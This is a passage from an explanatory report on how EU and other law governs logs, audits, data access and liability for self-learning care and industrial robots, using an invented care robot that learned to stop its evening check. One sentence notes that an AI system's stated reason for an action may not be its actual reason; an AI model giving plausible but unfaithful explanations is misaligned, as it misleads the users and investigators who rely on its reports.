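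Another gap is that the regulation mentions data on decisions but not weights, memories or snapshots. An entry with the care robot's score would be enough to explain the missed evening check. But an investigator with a year of a neural network's inputs and outputs couldn't replay its decisions without the matching snapshots.

The manufacturer of the care robot could also argue that the evening check needs no decision record. The regulation defines a safety function in terms of a protective measure against a risk, and the manufacturer's risk assessment covers hazards "generated by the machinery". If a woman slips beside her bed, the robot has not hurt her. The speed cap on the factory arm, by contrast, clearly protects people from the machine. The recording rules therefore suit cases where a robot hits someone much better than cases where it fails to help.

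### How far may a machine change itself?

Annex III also restricts learning directly. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and must be correctable at all times.

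The factory arm with the fixed speed cap would fit these rules well. But its network keeps learning, so the arm is arguably still a machine with self-evolving behaviour, and the controller that applies the cap would need a decision record. An investigator could use that record to see when the controller slowed the arm, but the regulation wouldn't require the manufacturer to keep the network that had output the higher speed.

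The risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. The text contains no test of whether the stated reason is the actual reason for the action, which is a weakness because language models readily produce plausible explanations.

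Anyone who makes what the law calls a "substantial modification" to a machine must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a machine meets the requirements. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

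Changes a product learns will rarely meet that definition if the manufacturer designed it to learn. The manufacturer planned for the robot to learn, even if it didn't foresee what one user would teach it. Losing the evening check also wouldn't require a guard or a stronger frame. In practice, the original risk assessment has to deal with most learned changes, because a new one will seldom follow.

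### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

Under the regulation, manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but the products listed in Part A of Annex I need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The list includes safety components and embedded systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, even though some safety systems need outside assessment because of it.

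Suppose a camera stops a metal press when it detects a hand. Its neural network was trained at the manufacturer's laboratory, and its weights haven't changed since. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, would still count this camera as self-evolving. It argues that the risk comes from the unpredictability of learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place. On this reading, nearly every safety function based on machine learning needs assessment by a notified body.

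By contrast, an Austrian industry presentation, Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), places fully trained AI outside these categories. Both organisations have a commercial interest in their reading, because Intertek sells assurance for AI systems and manufacturers would save the cost of outside assessment.

The dispute depends on two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023). Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that its makers programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The frozen camera can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its rules for recognising a hand, so it may meet only one of the two conditions. Recital 54 explains why self-evolving systems need outside assessment, and mentions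 their dependence on data and their opacity, both of which a frozen network also has.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, because "self-evolving" most naturally describes behaviour that keeps changing, and the passages on learning phases and intended evolution would serve little purpose in a law about frozen models. But the reasons given in recital 54 fit the broad reading better. A manufacturer has good reason to be cautious about relying on the narrow reading, because if that reading is wrong, the manufacturer will have sold machines without a compulsory certificate.

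Official guidance hasn't settled how the Machinery Regulation applies to AI safety functions. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the European Commission's guide to the regulation, reported a "wide variety of positions" on these functions in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). The AI chapter still lacked full agreement in the group's October report. On 5 November, the Commission's machinery experts endorsed four other chapters, including one on the tracing log, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

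Even an agreed chapter wouldn't be binding, because the Commission confirmed that the guide is purely supportive, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Many specialists want the term clarified, according to a document distributed by the German science news service idw. IBF Solutions reports that four European federations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and lifting equipment have asked for the two self-evolving categories to apply later.

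Both readings cover a system that keeps learning in use if its learning part performs a safety function, so whether it does matters more to a designer than which reading is correct. In the factory arm, the network learns, while a controller that doesn't learn performs the safety function. The manufacturer could therefore avoid the two self-evolving categories by keeping the network and controller separate.

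### What does the outside assessor examine?

Notified bodies have agreed to assess only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets*, 2026). For a robot arm with a learning scanner, the assessor would examine the scanner, and the manufacturer would remain responsible for checking that the arm can brake in time when fully extended and carrying a heavy part.

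A notified body issues a type-examination certificate after examining a product's design, and the certificate can last up to five years. A robot that learns every night could pass through more than 1,800 learned states in that time. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on the limits on learning that the assessor checked at the start.

The Commission can add product categories to Annex I if accident data justify it. But the draft minutes of the April meeting show that the study it commissioned relies mainly on workplace accidents. The researchers tried to include a European database that also covers injuries elsewhere, but its structure was incompatible. Injuries from home robots could therefore build up for some time without appearing in the figures the Commission uses to decide which machines need stricter assessment.

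### Logs and later changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant product law requires outside assessment. The Act's duties for these systems are due to apply from 2 August 2028.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify when the system may present a risk or may have been substantially modified, and it must support monitoring after sale. This meets the needs of an auditor of an adaptive system better than the Machinery Regulation's decision record does, because it covers changes in the system as well as its decisions. But the Act doesn't prescribe a format or require snapshots.

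Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work.

| Record | Contents | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, tracing log | interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | five years after the upload |
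| Machinery Regulation, decision record | data on safety-related decisions by software | one year after collection |
| AI Act, event log | events that help reveal risks and substantial modifications | six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |

Six months of logs may not be enough to investigate slow changes. At a high threshold, a CUSUM monitor takes 204 days on average to detect a doubled failure rate in one home. A provider that kept logs for only six months would by then have deleted those from the weeks when the change began, and would find it hard to argue that six months suited the robot's purpose.

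Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. If the system keeps learning after deployment, Article 15 also requires them to design it to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. The care robot got into such a loop once it stopped visiting.

After a serious incident, Article 73 prohibits a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. EU medical device law has a similar rule. Neither law expressly requires the provider to stop a robot's ordinary learning, although another night of learning could destroy the same evidence.

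The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 excludes from this definition any changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This resembles the US change-control plans for medical devices, but a European provider doesn't need a separate plan in that form.

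Suppose a care robot's documentation allows it to learn to schedule its evening check at any time between eight and ten. Moving the check from nine to half past eight would then be a change determined in advance. If the robot learned to drop the check altogether, that change would fall outside the documentation, and the provider would need a new conformity assessment if it affected compliance. This seems hard to apply to one robot in one home, because conformity assessment deals with a design that many copies share. It would be sensible to block the change or restore an earlier state instead.

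### Why did machinery leave the AI Act's direct regime?

A robot with an AI safety function would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's first annex to Section B. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and they do not include the duties on logs, monitoring and incident reports.

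The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These rules must reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including automatic logging, and its articles on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

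Parliament and the Council will each have two months to object to a draft the Commission has adopted, and either can extend the period by two months. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send them the text by about the start of April 2028.

The main argument for the move is that it avoids duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational risk organisation, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. Machinery law already contains rules for self-evolving behaviour, and the people who apply it know how presses and robot arms injure workers. The omnibus also requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

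Critics can object that Parliament and the Council have replaced enacted rules with rules the Commission has yet to write. EUROGIP itself notes that the real effect will depend on the Commission's delegated acts. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, reports that the amendment appeared at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

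Trade unions have a more specific reason for concern, because the list of articles that the delegated acts must reflect leaves out Article 26. That article requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, and requires organisations that use such systems to keep the logs they control. The Commission could propose similar duties elsewhere, and national employment law may already contain some. But the omnibus doesn't oblige the Commission to carry these duties over, and in a factory the employer may well hold the only copy of a robot's log.

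The list also omits the exception for changes determined in advance. Manufacturers would then depend on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification. That definition is more favourable to them, because an unplanned change that makes the AI less accurate counts as substantial only if it requires new physical protection or changes to the safety controls.

The omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in all products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then for AI-specific rules even without the move. The move would cause a gap only if the delegated acts came late, because the AI Act's own duties wouldn't apply to machinery in the meantime.

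The argument over frozen models also affects these future rules. They will cover AI that the Act classes as high-risk, a classification that depends partly on whether machinery law requires outside assessment. If a frozen safety camera doesn't count as self-evolving and no other category covers it, the new logging and monitoring requirements may not apply to it either.

### Which rules reach which robot?

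An industrial arm is plainly machinery, but a household care robot is a harder case. The Machinery Regulation excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. Recital 18 gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi. The regulation doesn't define a household appliance, so a robot that fetches drinks and watches for falls may or may not count as one. If it does count, neither the tracing log nor the decision record would be compulsory.

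The AI Act could still apply directly to an excluded robot, because radio equipment remains in Section A, but only if the robot's AI is a safety component in a product that needs outside assessment. The omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" by tying a safety function to the provider's stated purpose, and one recital leaves out AI intended only for user assistance or convenience. A company that sold the evening check as a friendly greeting would be more likely to avoid the rules than one that sold it as fall detection. But a component also qualifies if its failure endangers people, so calling the check a greeting might not be enough to avoid them.

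The omnibus keeps medical devices in Section A, so the AI Act's duties will apply directly to a care robot that is a medical device if its AI is high-risk. Two measures could reduce those duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where a Section A law already gives equivalent protection, and these may limit the AI Act's articles on logging and log retention. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a separate reform of device law.

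| Rule | Industrial arm | Household care robot | Care robot that is a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation's recording duties | yes | yes, unless it is a household appliance | only where more specific than device law |
| AI Act's logging duties, directly | no | possibly, through radio equipment law | yes, if its AI is high-risk |
| AI requirements still to come in the Machinery Regulation | yes, if its AI is high-risk | yes, if it is machinery and its AI is high-risk | unclear, as the AI Act applies directly |
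| Main robot safety standard | ISO 10218 | ISO 13482 | neither |

The decision record in the first row applies only to machines with self-evolving behaviour.

Many robots will be exempt from the new rules because of their age. Manufacturers may keep supplying machines that they placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027. A robot arm sold in December 2026 could keep learning for ten years without either record. The AI Act has a wider exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, later units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The omnibus doesn't specify whether learning in a customer's home can count as a design change.

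### What do the standards add?

Laws of this kind set goals, and technical standards describe ways to reach them. A manufacturer may choose another method, but if it follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has formally recognised for a particular law), authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers.

The standard most relevant to the tracing log is prEN 50742, on protecting machines against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate changes to their software and data. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft that covers tracing logs and the collection of evidence. The Commission's April minutes gave October 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. They also describe a review of about 670 existing machinery standards, some of which will carry restrictions because they don't cover the new requirements on AI.

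ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in all kinds of AI systems and was available as a draft in 2025. It describes common logging capabilities and a shared structure for recorded events, called an information model, for use alongside risk management. A common structure would address the problem that the ethical black box's private fields differ from one company to the next.

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The 2025 edition gives more detailed functional safety requirements, adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people. These changes help an auditor check the arm's speed cap, but they do not provide a scheme for recording what the arm has learned.

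The corresponding standard for care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. It covers robots that do household tasks, support a person's movements or carry people, but excludes medical devices. It treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, which would give an assessor a reason to ask about the evening check. A revision under way widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in general.

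IEEE 7001, the transparency standard that Winfield and colleagues described as a draft in 2021, is now final. It defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. No EU law requires it, but a buyer could require one of these levels in a contract.

UN Regulation No. 157 is a binding rule for automated cars, covering systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The car must record when the system is switched on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and time, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version installed at that moment. A note in the regulation equates 2,500 entries with about six months of use.

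This identifies which version acted, as long as the software changes only through updates. It also needs little storage, because the car records a few kinds of event rather than a continuous stream of sensor data. A similar rule for the care robot would also have to require an entry whenever the learned state changed, and its list of events would have to include checks the robot decided not to make.

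### Outside the EU

In the United Kingdom, the rules differ between Northern Ireland and Great Britain. The EU Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there. According to an official explanation published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, only the omnibus's article on machinery affects Northern Ireland, not its changes to the AI Act. That article obliges the Commission to add the missing AI requirements to machinery law, so they should reach Northern Ireland too. In Great Britain, the government intends to keep recognising machines that carry the EU's CE mark and to update its own 2008 regulations along similar lines.

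South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, a category that includes some medical devices, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep documents showing what they did. These documents would help an auditor assess the company's procedures, but they do not record an individual robot's decisions.

Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use, and relies on cooperation more than on penalties. It doesn't set a retention period for robot logs. Japanese manufacturers can use ISO 13482 to show that their care robots are safe.

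China's closest counterpart to a recorder rule for robots is also a rule for cars. GB 44497-2024, a compulsory national standard, requires data recorders in vehicles with automated driving and applies to new vehicle types from 2026. Chinese cybersecurity law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Those logs could include records of a home robot's connections to its maker's servers, but not what the robot learned from its user.

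## Who may read the logs, and how is the recorded person protected?

A log detailed enough to explain why the care robot stopped its evening check would also show when the robot's user goes to bed, who visits her and how often she seems confused. An insurer or a relative in a dispute over her might want that record as much as an investigator would. In a factory, a robot arm that learns its timing from the crew may record how fast each person works and when they pause.

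Leaving people out of the log would protect them but would often hide the cause of an accident. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents involving robots and similar machines. Only about 20% happened while the machine was running automatically without a disturbance. Many happened while somebody was dealing with a fault, so an investigator would need to know what that person did.

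### What data-protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. A company that decides why and how a robot stores such information must have a legal basis. It must collect the data for a stated purpose, collect only what is necessary for that purpose, and delete the data when they are no longer necessary. "To find out why a safety function did not act" is specific enough for someone to work out which data to keep and for how long, while "in case something happens" is probably too vague to justify continuous video from a bedroom.

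The stated purpose also limits later uses. An employer that keeps the arm's log to investigate injuries can't simply use it to rank the crew by speed. Winfield and colleagues describe a similar limit at airlines, where managers don't normally use the safety department's findings for discipline, so that staff will report problems openly. Workers who expected the log to count against them might stop correcting the arm, which would leave it learning from a less representative sample. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

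The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. The retention periods in machinery law give a manufacturer a reason to keep only the records those periods cover, not a year of bedroom pictures as well.

Consent is a weak legal basis for a safety log. It must be informed and freely given, and the person can withdraw it at any time. If the woman withdrew hers, a manufacturer relying only on consent would have to stop recording, perhaps as her health was getting worse. The manufacturer could instead rely on a legal duty or a legitimate interest in safety, though health data need a further justification, such as providing care.

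Dementia makes consent harder. The GDPR has no special procedure for adults who cannot understand what they are agreeing to, so national law determines who may decide for them. This may be a guardian or someone the woman appointed while she was well. In many countries, her daughter would not have this authority automatically, and the daughter might want a camera that her mother would have refused. The woman's ability to understand the question might also vary from day to day, so a signature from the day of delivery is poor evidence of what she wanted a year later.

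A home robot may record visitors, such as a neighbour, who have not consented. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities in a household, but not a manufacturer that stores the data on its servers. A paid carer could sign a consent form, but regulators rarely treat an employee's consent as free, because an employee who refuses could lose work. The manufacturer could reduce the problem by blurring everyone except the user, but the recordings might then not show who dismissed the robot.

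### Deletion can falsify the evidence

Suppose a carer sat with the woman on one of the fourteen evenings, waved the robot away, and later asked the manufacturer to delete all her data. Engineers could easily delete the log entry. But her wave also lowered the robot's score, which would otherwise have stayed just above the cut-off. If the engineers recalculated the working robot's score without the wave, the evening visits would resume. If they also changed the stored snapshots, they would create false evidence, because a replay of the evening of the fall would show the robot going to the bedroom door.

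Despite the right to deletion, a company may keep data that the law requires it to keep or that somebody needs for a legal claim. The woman can also demand that the company keep data about her that it would otherwise delete, if she needs the data for a claim. But she must ask before the company deletes the data, and she may not think to do so while she is in hospital.

A neural network's weights may themselves be personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. An adapter that had learned from one woman in one flat would be hard to call anonymous. If the manufacturer deletes only the pictures, the adapter still contains what the robot learned from them, but deleting the adapter would leave the investigator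 without the version that acted.

Retraining without the deleted examples, as in Abdullah X's method, produces a clean version, but that version never controlled the robot. The manufacturer could install the clean version and keep the old one sealed for as long as a claim is possible. It should also log the date and reason for each deletion and the number of entries removed, so that an investigator can tell a deleted event from one that never happened. The manufacturer can delete an entry without breaking the hash chain if it computes the chain over encrypted entries, because destroying an entry's key makes that entry unreadable but leaves the chain unchanged.

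### What each privacy measure costs the investigator

The simplest protection is to keep the log on the robot, where the manufacturer can't browse it. An investigator then needs the robot, and the only copy could be lost in a fire, a theft or a factory reset. The manufacturer also can't search the logs for drift. The robot could run its own CUSUM monitor and send out only the alarms, but if the manufacturer had set the monitor to count the wrong thing, nobody outside the home would notice.

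Encryption with a split key lets a copy leave the home without giving any one party the power to read it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42. The robot picks a random number, say 15, and computes three shares:

share = 42 + 15 × holder's number

The woman or her representative is holder 1 and gets 57, the manufacturer is holder 2 and gets 72, and a public authority is holder 3 and gets 87. The woman and the authority can combine their shares to open the log even if the manufacturer refuses. The value rises by 30 from holder 1 to holder 3, or 15 per holder, and subtracting 15 from 57 gives 42, which opens the log. If the woman has died, the manufacturer and the authority can open it.

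One share alone must reveal nothing about the key. Real systems ensure this by using remainders, as the toy hash function did, and far larger numbers. The woman's share, 57, would then fit every possible key equally well.

Once two holders have rebuilt a key, they can read everything it protects. A new key each week would let them open only the records from the five weeks between the first dismissal and the fall. This arrangement delays the investigator, and the evidence is lost for good if two holders lose their shares.

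Recording features instead of video removes much of the intrusion. A robot could reduce a picture of a person to 17 points on the body, each with two coordinates and a confidence value. At two bytes per number, that takes 102 bytes, about 1/3,000 the size of the picture in the draft black box standard. But the robot's own software produces the features, so if it mistook the woman on the floor for a rolled-up blanket, the log would contain no person and the investigator would have no picture to reveal the mistake. The investigator also couldn't rerun the vision system, because its inputs wouldn't have been saved. The log still wouldn't be anonymous, since the way somebody moves can identify them and reveal an illness.

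The robot might instead keep detailed data only around incidents, as car recorders do. This suits collisions, which a sensor can detect. The woman's fall would not have triggered recording, because the robot didn't detect it, and neither would the dismissals, because they weren't incidents. This approach would have worked only if the manufacturer had counted a change in learned behaviour as an incident, such as the score first falling below 0.2.

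The evening check needs only a list of visits and responses, not pictures. Privacy and evidence conflict much more when a robot learns from video, because its training data are the pictures its user would most want deleted.

### What can a user demand?

Anyone whom the robot records can ask for a copy of their personal data under the GDPR. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, adds a right to the data that a connected product generates. It has applied since 12 September 2025 (Simmons & Simmons, *Regulating Data*, 2026). The right belongs to the user, meaning whoever owns or rents the product or receives a related service. The woman qualifies if the robot is hers. In a factory, the user is normally the employer, so an injured worker would have to rely on the GDPR.

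The company that holds the data must give them to the user free of charge in a machine-readable format. The user can also have them sent to somebody else, such as an engineer who works for her lawyer. The text of Article 3 published by Lexaris requires the provider of a related service, such as cloud software that the robot needs to work, to explain before a user signs up who is expected to hold the data, how to have them sent to somebody else and how to complain.

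The Act's recitals exclude information that a company derives from the data with complex proprietary algorithms. The woman's responses to the robot are probably covered, a neural network's weights probably are not, and the score is a borderline case. She could therefore obtain the list of fourteen dismissals without the learned state that shows what the robot learned from them. The list might be enough if that state is a single score, but not if it is a network.

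A company can also refuse to hand over trade secrets in exceptional cases. According to the text of Article 4 published by Hannes Snellman, it must justify each refusal in writing with objective reasons and notify the authorities, and the user can challenge the refusal in court. One of the listed reasons is the "uniqueness and novelty" of the product, which a manufacturer of learning robots could easily cite.

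Refusing to share trade secrets may become easier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Data Act and the GDPR as part of a reform called the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the omnibus on AI. During the negotiations, the Presidency of the Council of the European Union suggested relaxing the conditions for such refusals. In comments circulated by the Council in June 2026, Czechia objected that the text would make the exemptions widely applicable and undermine the Data Act's main principles. The objection seems right for accident investigations, because the data most useful for explaining learned behaviour are also the easiest to call secret.

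### What can a court order?

An injured person who sues can get much more. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless. It treats software as a product and covers products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026.

The claimant first has to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The woman might do this with her daughter's testimony that the robot used to come every evening and then stopped. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. Under the explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), this includes documents that the company has to create by compiling existing evidence, such as a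 table of visits and scores. The recitals don't mention requiring the company to run a replay. If the manufacturer pleads trade secrecy, the court can limit who sees the documents or attends the hearing, so secrecy is a weaker ground for withholding evidence than under the Data Act.

The woman gives up some of her own privacy in return, because the manufacturer can ask the court to make her disclose evidence too, which might include her medical records.

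She would still have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the directive lets her rely on several presumptions, which the manufacturer may rebut.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence | a defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | a defect |
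| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | a defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | that the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | the defect, the causal link or both |

Missing logs can count against the manufacturer under the second rule. The recitals give the example of a product without the logging equipment that the law requires. A robot that lacked the decision record required by the Machinery Regulation would be presumed defective.

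The outcome is less clear if the manufacturer kept a log and then lawfully deleted it. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company still has. The woman has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable, usually within an overall limit of ten years, but some minimum retention periods are a year or less. She would probably have to rely on the last rule in the table. She would have a fair chance, because the recitals name machine learning as a source of technical complexity and don't require a claimant to explain how an AI system works.

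A manufacturer that believes its robots usually work well has more to gain from keeping the records, even if keeping none might seem safest. Without them, it would have no evidence to rebut a presumption against it.

### "She taught it to do that"

The manufacturer's most obvious defence is that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Under the directive, a company normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale. But it can't use this defence if the defect is due to software within its control, which includes software it can still update. A learned score or set of weights would probably count as part of the software.

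Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users too, so a robot sold to frail people has to be safe even for someone who waves it away every evening.

The manufacturer could still argue that the woman was partly at fault, which can reduce the compensation. A court would have little reason to find her at fault for waving if nobody had told her what the wave would teach the robot. A third party's act, such as her daughter's decision to turn down the robot's voice, wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the woman.

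Under the directive's recitals, continuous learning can substantially modify a product, which then counts as newly supplied on the day of the change. But where product safety law has a test for substantial modification, the directive uses that test, and few learned changes would meet the narrow one in the Machinery Regulation.

### Are the member states ready?

Each EU country has to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Northern Ireland has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria had not introduced a government bill by 4 December,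 according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

Delay matters to claimants because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. An Austrian hurt by a robot bought in mid-December might have to sue under the old law, although the courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws also differ on disclosure. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a company to compile new documents. Finland's draft limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented, and doesn't allow fines to enforce them. A Finnish claimant might therefore receive raw logs where a Danish one receives a readable history. But Finland's draft is stricter on manufacturers in that it doesn't let them argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. Most of the other countries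 in the comparison keep that defence, and a robot's manufacturer might try to use it if nobody expected the behaviour the robot learned.

### The manufacturer has the logs and the experts

A court can order a company to hand over a log, but the people who receive it still have to interpret it. The manufacturer knows what each code means, how the robot learns and which software can read the files. Ojewale and colleagues note that outside auditors of AI systems typically get only a limited view of internal processes and logs. In their hypothetical hospital case, the history of a note-writing assistant is spread across the vendor's documents, the hospital's settings, software tools and emails, so neither the vendor nor the hospital could reconstruct it alone.

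After a Tesla driver died in a crash in Florida in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board had to rely on Tesla to decode the car's data, because no commercial tool could read them.

In a later case, the parties also disputed access to the data. In April 2019, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have key data from the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the lawyers hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent them to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding them deliberately. The data were used as evidence at the trial, where the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

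The victims' side succeeded because a copy had survived in the wreck and someone outside the company could read it. The owner of a home robot whose learned state exists only on the manufacturer's servers would have no copy for an outsider to read.

When nobody can read the machine's logs, the nearest person may get the blame. Winfield and colleagues cite work on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures that they didn't fully control. In the invented home, that person could be the carer who didn't look in on the evening of the fall.

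### Who would investigate?

Aviation deals with this imbalance by having an independent public body lead the investigation. That body draws on the manufacturer's expertise but decides what to publish. The aim is to prevent future accidents, and EU law restricts the use of protected evidence, such as witness statements, for other purposes. A court can still order its release if the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

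This separation would suit adaptive robots, because the people who taught the robot are often the best witnesses. A carer is more likely to admit that she told it to keep quiet if her employer can't use the statement against her. But the woman needs evidence for her claim. An investigator could meet both needs by protecting witnesses' statements while leaving the robot's logs available to the court.

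No country appears to have an independent body dedicated to robot accidents. In 2020 Winfield and colleagues found no established process for investigating accidents with social robots. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close for self-driving vehicles, providing for inspectors who investigate accidents without assigning blame. The Dutch Safety Board can investigate serious accidents in many sectors and could in principle investigate one caused by a robot.

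Labour inspectorates investigate robot accidents in factories, but they also enforce the law, so workers and employers have reason to be careful about what they tell inspectors. The inspectorates' records are also incomplete. According to Winfield and colleagues, a search for "robot" in the US workplace safety agency's accident reports since 1984 found 29 deaths, whereas a US research institute counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Accidents outside workplaces are even harder to find. The team learned only from newspapers that a shopping-mall security robot had bruised a child's leg.

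A national body would probably not investigate a single fall in one flat. Airlines and hospitals carry out most investigations themselves, often within days or weeks, but a woman who lives alone with a robot has no safety department to investigate a fall. Her care agency might do it, but it would need access to the logs and an engineer who doesn't work for the manufacturer.

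## How could an audit requirement for care and industrial robots be written?

An independent engineer could help the woman after her fall only if the right records existed, and current law doesn't require a manufacturer to keep a copy of what its robot had learned. A better requirement would have to name these records, because developers don't seem to keep them routinely.

### What do developers log now?

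*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines whether machine-learning software produces the logs a continuous audit would need. In a continuous audit, software checks a system's records all the time instead of once a year. The researchers studied 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used tools for privacy, fairness, explanation or security. They extracted 2,937 lines of code that write to a log and classified a random sample of 340.

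Of those lines, 249 recorded no measurement and mostly held debugging messages. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance such as accuracy, and 15 recorded the model's weights. The purpose of the other 11 was unclear. The researchers saw projects calculate fairness measures without logging them.

The team then drew up a list of what such software should log and asked the projects' contributors about it. They had 2,735 addresses and received 22 replies. All 22 respondents agreed that logging performance was essential, and 18 agreed about reliability and safety. But when asked what they actually recorded, 20 named accuracy and similar measures, and only one named the performance of encryption. One respondent explained that "the top-down commitment is missing".

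The survey is weak evidence about industry because it drew so few replies, over half of them from researchers. The code is better evidence, but it comes from open-source projects rather than robots, and it doesn't show what companies record once a product is in use. The proposed list also wouldn't be enough for a robot. Its safety entries concern how software encrypts data, so a care robot could log everything on the list and still keep no record of the fourteen dismissals.

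### Nine draft clauses

Regulators in several countries now want audit trails that are automatic, reveal tampering and are complete enough to reconstruct a system's decisions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The audit trail for an adaptive robot also needs to record how the robot changed.

Each demand also needs a test that a product can fail. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a robustness test has to specify the component, its expected behaviour, the disturbances, the procedure and the criteria for passing. A demand for "adequate logging" specifies none of these.

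Where a clause below builds on a published proposal, the text names the proposal. The wording, tests and numbers are a new synthesis, and nobody has tried them on a product.

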